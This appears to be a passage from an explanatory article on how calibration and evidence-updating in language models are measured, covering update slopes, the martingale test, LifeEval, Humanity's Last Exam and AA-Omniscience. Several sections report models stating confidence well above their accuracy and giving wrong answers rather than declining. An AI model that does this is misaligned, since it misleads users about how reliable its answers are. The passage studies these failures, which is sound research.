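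Noise can have the same effect even if a model always updates. Evidence sensitivity measures how far the model moves per unit of shift the evidence warrants. The slope measures how much shift was warranted per unit the model moved. If both come from straight-line fits, their product is the square of the correlation between actual and warranted shifts. With a correlation of 0.5, the product is 0.25, so both numbers can be 0.5. The model then under-updates by the first measure but over-updates by the second. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only when the model's shifts follow the evidence closely.

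### Good starting points and leaked outcomes

Another way to judge updates by outcomes is to measure how much probability a model moves towards the correct answer. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, find two problems with this measure. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold. All the questions were resolved after the models' training data ended. Each model forecast every question at four levels of evidence:

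1. The question alone.
2. Neutral background.
3. A short summary of the facts.
4. Further supporting facts, with analysis.

The models gave three forecasts at each level, and the researchers averaged them. They then fitted a line to the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. The slope is the average gain in that probability per level, so unlike the slope in the biology study, its ideal value is not 1.

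The first problem is that a good prior limits the gain. A model that starts with 90% on the correct outcome can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 50% can gain 50. If the levels are numbered 0 to 3 and the probabilities are a₀ to a₃, the fitted gain per level is

(−1.5a₀ − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 1.5a₃) / 5

If the probability never falls, the gain is largest when the model stays at a₀ for two levels and then jumps to 1. The maximum is 0.4 × (1 − a₀), which is 0.20 for a model that starts at 50% and 0.04 for one that starts at 90%. A model with a smaller gain than another may therefore just have started with a higher probability. Shifts in log-odds have no such maximum.

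The models in the experiment were well below their ceilings, so the ceilings did not determine their scores. Whether models with worse priors gained more varied between three sets of questions. But accounting for the starting point did matter when Jenkins and Cardei used a model's progress by the third level to predict its final Brier score. The link between more progress and a better final score became about three times as strong when they controlled for the model's starting Brier score.

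The second problem is how researchers prepare the evidence. Jenkins and Cardei had a language model write it. In one version, the model had access to the question's outcome but was instructed not to reveal it, and in the other it had no access to the outcome.

| Evidence writer | Average probability of the true outcome, no evidence | With all the evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the outcome | 52.1% | 68.7% | 16.6 points |
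| Did not know the outcome | 51.9% | 56.6% | 4.7 points |

About 72% of the apparent effect of the evidence disappeared when the writer didn't know the outcome. An audit had found explicit signs of leaked answers in only 1.67% of the informed writer's texts, but a writer can also favour the correct side through the choice of facts and how strongly they are put. Jenkins and Cardei point out that the uninformed writer may also have produced weaker evidence because the decisive facts emerged only shortly before the questions were resolved, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

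A gain of 4.7 points also doesn't mean that the models under-updated. The average gain depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on how the model uses it, and nobody measured the strength separately in this experiment. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster starts at 50%, and the evidence moves it to either 68% or 32%. The outcome it favors then happens 68% of the time, so the average probability it gives to the true outcome is 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%. For that average to reach 69%, the evidence would have to move the forecaster to 81% or 19%.

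A leak would distort the test by Igoe and colleagues in a different way. If a writer always favours the true side, even weak-looking evidence reliably points to the right answer. A model that updates according to how strong the evidence looks would then move less than the outcomes justify, and its slope would be above 1. Their benchmark reduces this risk because a script selected real measurements by fixed rules and left out the result the model had to predict. With the bridge claims, a tester should likewise choose the archive paragraphs without knowing which years are correct.

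When the writer didn't know the outcome, the average gain per level ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2.5 points for GPT-5, but with only 40 questions, these differences were too small to rank the models by skill. The choice of question explained 85% of the variation in the final Brier scores, while the choice of model explained 0.5%. A tester comparing two models therefore needs to give both the same large set of questions.

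### Predictable revisions

A tester can also look for faulty updates without knowing any outcomes. If a forecaster expects new evidence to raise its confidence from 60% to around 70% on average, its confidence should already be around 70%. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the prior. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

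In the railway example, the traveller's 20% rises to 60% on the one Sunday in five with a notice and falls to 10% on the others. The average is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 20% again.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for the property by regressing the change in a model's confidence on its confidence before the change. The coefficient should be zero. A positive coefficient means that high confidence tends to rise further, or fall less, than low confidence, which they call belief entrenchment.

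The researchers applied the test to written reasoning by six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The tasks were forecasting real events, judging opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. They didn't trust the models' stated confidence or token probabilities to reflect the models' beliefs, so they had GPT-4o score how confident each step of the reasoning sounded.

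When a model reasoned alone, the coefficient was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. With a coefficient of 0.103, a model that starts at 80% gains about 2 percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 60%, and the gap can grow over many steps. Larger coefficients were associated with worse Brier scores in forecasting. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no coefficient differed significantly from zero.

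The scoring method could account for part of the result. If a model writes its first thoughts tentatively and its conclusion firmly, the judge may record rising confidence where only the wording has changed. The experiment also covered only the models' own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave the response to new outside evidence for future work. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) similarly applies the martingale property to the sequence of answers a model generates by itself. The property rules out systematic drift in that sequence.

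When the check is applied to outside evidence, it can fail because of either a bad prior or a bad update. For example, it can fail for a traveller who wrongly starts at 80% and for another who wrongly starts at 5%, even if both then use the notice board correctly.

| Starting estimate | With a notice | Without a notice | Average after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 64% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
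| 5% | 24% | 2.3% | 6.6% |

The high estimate falls on average and the low one rises, so the regression would give a negative coefficient even though both travellers follow Bayes' rule. Priors that are too extreme therefore push the coefficient down, as does random error in measuring the prior. Neither could produce the positive coefficients that He and colleagues found, but priors that are too cautious could, because good evidence would then tend to move the model further in the direction it already leaned.

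A model that ignores all evidence passes the check, since its confidence never changes and its coefficient is exactly zero. The check also works only if evidence arrives as it would in ordinary use. If a tester shows a chatbot only archive paragraphs that contradict its answers, its confidence should fall predictably, even if it is updating correctly.

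## What calibration tests show about frontier chat models

Benchmarks usually test calibration more simply than the experiments in the last two sections do. The model sees each question once and gives an answer and a confidence level. The tester then compares confidence with accuracy across all the questions.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 this way, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

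That nine-point gap depends heavily on the questions. The next table shows stated confidence, then the share of right answers, for four of the models on three of the six question sets.

| Model | Logic puzzles (LSAT) | Reading passages (SAT) | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89%, 34% | 86%, 84% | 95%, 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 36% | 79%, 93% | 92%, 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71%, 45% | 83%, 99% | 92%, 97% |
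| o3 | 82%, 97% | 76%, 98% | 83%, 98% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 points on the reading passages. The puzzles weren't hard for o3, which was underconfident on all three sets.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. People were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Difficulty lowers accuracy, but confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. A model whose stated confidence is always about 85% will look overconfident or underconfident depending on which questions the tester picks.

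### Varying difficulty within one kind of question

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in more than difficulty. Testers could instead sort questions by how often the model gets them right, but this would create part of the effect by itself, since some questions would count as hard only because the model was unlucky on them.

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid both problems. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For an American man who has reached 25, a model might estimate 78 and give a 35% probability that this is within five years.

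The researchers then calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. In this example, they add up the probabilities that a man who has reached 25 dies at each age from 73 to 83. They can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, whereas most calibration tests compare it only with a right or wrong answer.

Each question has a best possible guess, and the probability that this guess falls within the allowed range is the highest score any model can get. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus that probability. For example, it is easy to guess an 80-year-old man's age at death to within 20 years, but hard to guess a newborn's to within one year. The question states the allowed range, so a model has information about how hard the task is.

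On the hardest questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% with a range of one year, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Widening the range raised the true probability by 82 percentage points but stated confidence by only 46.

To measure this for each model, the researchers regressed overconfidence (stated confidence minus true probability) on difficulty. Suppose a model always makes the best guess on two questions, an easy one with a ceiling of 90% and a hard one with a ceiling of 10%. The hard question is 80 points more difficult.

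| Confidence, easy question | Confidence, hard question | Overconfidence, easy | Overconfidence, hard | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.6% | −10 | +3.6 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 58.4% | −10 | +48.4 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 80% | −10 | +70 | 1 |

In the last row, confidence doesn't change with difficulty, so each point that the chance of success falls adds a point of overconfidence, and the coefficient is 1. In general, confidence falls by 1 minus the coefficient for each point that the chance of success falls. The six chat models had an average coefficient of 0.73, so their confidence fell by about a quarter of what it should have. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17.

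These are the LifeEval results for six of the eleven:

| Model | Type | Average confidence | True probability | ECE | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
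| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

GPT-4o has a slightly lower calibration error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence responds much less to question difficulty. The ECE can hide this, as it did for the base-rate forecaster, because errors on easy and hard questions can cancel out.

### Reasoning or a memorized table

Several models may have done well on LifeEval because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each written explanation for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek R1's responses, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. A model that has memorized the tables can recall the right probability without judging its own uncertainty.

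Memory can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed strong evidence of memory in only one response. Its coefficient was 0.177 on the 692 responses with no sign of memory, almost the same as before. For o3, the coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412 on such responses, but there were only 36 of them. The advantage of reasoning models is therefore well supported for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and less certain for o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

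All eleven models received a prompt to reason briefly before answering, so writing out some reasoning can't by itself explain the difference between reasoning and chat models. Reasoning models also gave more precise numbers, stating a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of their answers, compared with 91.4% for chat models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Frontier models had some of their worst calibration figures on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The models give each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

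The benchmark uses root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Squaring makes large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. The ten answers from the first section have an ECE of 0.15 and an RMS error of 0.158, or about 16 points.

These results appeared in January 2026, when most of the models were already old:

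| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

Low accuracy accounts for much of this calibration error. A model that gives 92% confidence for every answer has an error of 7 points on a test where it is right 85% of the time, and 89 points on one where it is right 3% of the time.

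If a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy rises, its calibration error should fall by about as much. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 17 points and the error fell by 16, so better answers can explain the whole improvement. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy rose by about 23 points and the error fell by 39. The other 16 points probably reflect a change in the confidence OpenAI's models state. However, GPT-5 came out after the questions were public, and developers may have used them.

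Accuracy doesn't fully determine calibration error. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard (last updated August 7, 2025), models with accuracies between 18% and 22% had calibration errors from 34 to 72. The RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model with an error of 34 and an accuracy of 20.3% can't have had an average stated confidence above about 54%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) had already reported much lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

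The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates the calibration error. They tried each submission on several frontier models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence would get about 900 right. If the organisers kept only the questions it got wrong, its confidence would still be 90% but its accuracy would be zero, an error of 90 points. The effect is smaller for newer models that weren't used in the selection, but it remains if they tend to make the same mistakes as the older ones.

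An error of 80 points on this test doesn't mean that a model's confidence is 80 points too high in ordinary use, because the test's questions are unusually obscure. A good forecaster would arguably notice this and lower its confidence, and judging by the leaderboard, some models do this more than others.

The Center for AI Safety also includes miscalibration on HLE among the six tests in a risk index for frontier models, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A model could improve its score on this test just by learning more answers.

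### What post-training did to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but much less so after post-training.

One likely reason is that pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, while post-training often rewards answers people prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users like confident answers, training on their ratings may teach models to state more confidence than they should.

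OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination to a different incentive. It argues that standard training and evaluation, like the right-or-wrong reward described earlier, favor guessing over admitting uncertainty.

The GPT-4 result doesn't apply directly to current chat models, partly because many of them reason before they answer. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", its next-token probability for C will be close to 100% even if it was unsure when it began. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem with GPT-4o and the Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and usually had a slightly larger ECE, but the researchers caution that the written reasoning had biased the token probabilities.

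Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. The reasoning models went through extensive reinforcement learning and still did better on LifeEval than most chat models, and training on proper scores, covered earlier, can improve stated confidence directly. The effect depends on what the training rewards. Measuring that effect in a current model would require versions from before and after post-training, but Michael and colleagues had only finished models.

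### Answering and abstaining in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis that has results for much newer models. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

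When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13, mainly because it knew more answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the same version of the test.

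Artificial Analysis (2026) also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. On September 9, 2026, it listed a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it didn't reduce its errors just by refusing more questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports scores on the new version, which are not comparable with the earlier ones because of this change. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by taking the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

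| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Excluding partial answers, about 76% of Fable's answers are right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's. Fable knows more, but Carbon's answers are more reliable. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

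A hallucination rate does not measure calibration. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Answering every question also raises its score on average, because a wrong answer subtracts only as much as a right one adds. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because whenever it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of refusing. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version of the benchmark, at 1%.

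The fall from 92% to 51% is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra declines to answer more often when it would have been wrong. It doesn't show whether answers to which Astra assigns a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Models that do well on other tests can still give poor probabilities, as the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology hypotheses showed.

Developers' own figures often measure something other than calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes a test of the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI counts how often the new response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but neither uses a stated confidence. The conversations are also a selected sample, like the HLE questions, and OpenAI warns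 that error rates in normal use should be much lower.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a separate hallucination rate, which changed twice in two days. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first version, on September 3, put the rate at 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A version from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original numbers were back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as Astra's whole rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card doesn't give the number of test questions. Readers can't compare OpenAI's 4.2% with the 51% from Artificial Analysis without knowing what OpenAI asked and what denominator it used.

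*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists related tests for invented facts, false premises and giving in to pressure, and says the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all of them. The summary uses "calibration" to mean expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low, which is broader than agreement between a stated probability and a frequency.

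### One question with one set of evidence

All these tests keep the evidence for each question fixed, so their scores don't show whether a model updates on new evidence. If a tester had questioned the chatbots from the bridge example only before they read the archive paragraph, model A would have passed even though it ignores evidence, and model B would have failed even though it updates correctly.

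Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that came a little closer to testing whether models update on evidence. People tended to become less overconfident after doing a task, whereas the chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident, even when they had done badly. The new evidence was the chatbot's own performance, so how much its confidence should have changed depends on how well it could tell that it was doing badly.

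HaluEval, one of the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, looks more like the bridge case. Each item gives the model a short passage, a question and an answer, and the model outputs a probability that the answer is right. About 52% of the answers were true and the others were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities averaged 95.7%. Even if it gave every true answer 100%, its average for the fabricated ones must have been at least 91%.

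This looks like a model ignoring the passage, but the test can't establish that because it didn't measure the model's confidence without the passage. If that confidence would also have been 91%, the passage had no effect, but if it would have been 99%, the passage cut the model's odds by a factor of about ten. The prompt also attributed the answer to the model and included an instruction not to change it, and the experiments with Gemma 3 showed that a model can become more confident in an answer just because it seems to be its own. A tester could separate these explanations by running the same items with and without the passage, and with the answer attributed to someone else.

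A small change would turn LifeEval into a test of updating. The age a person has already reached is evidence about when they will die, and life tables show how strong that evidence is. In the current version, the model makes a new guess for each age, so the claim it rates changes along with the evidence. The tester could instead keep the same claim throughout, such as that a man will die in his eighties. Suppose that of 100 men who reach 25, 50 live to 80 and 17 of those live to 90. The claim then has a probability of 33% for a man known to have reached 25, and 66% for one known to have reached 80. A model that gives 60% both times has ignored the evidence. A model that goes from 60% to 86% started too high but updated by the right amount, multiplying its odds by about four.
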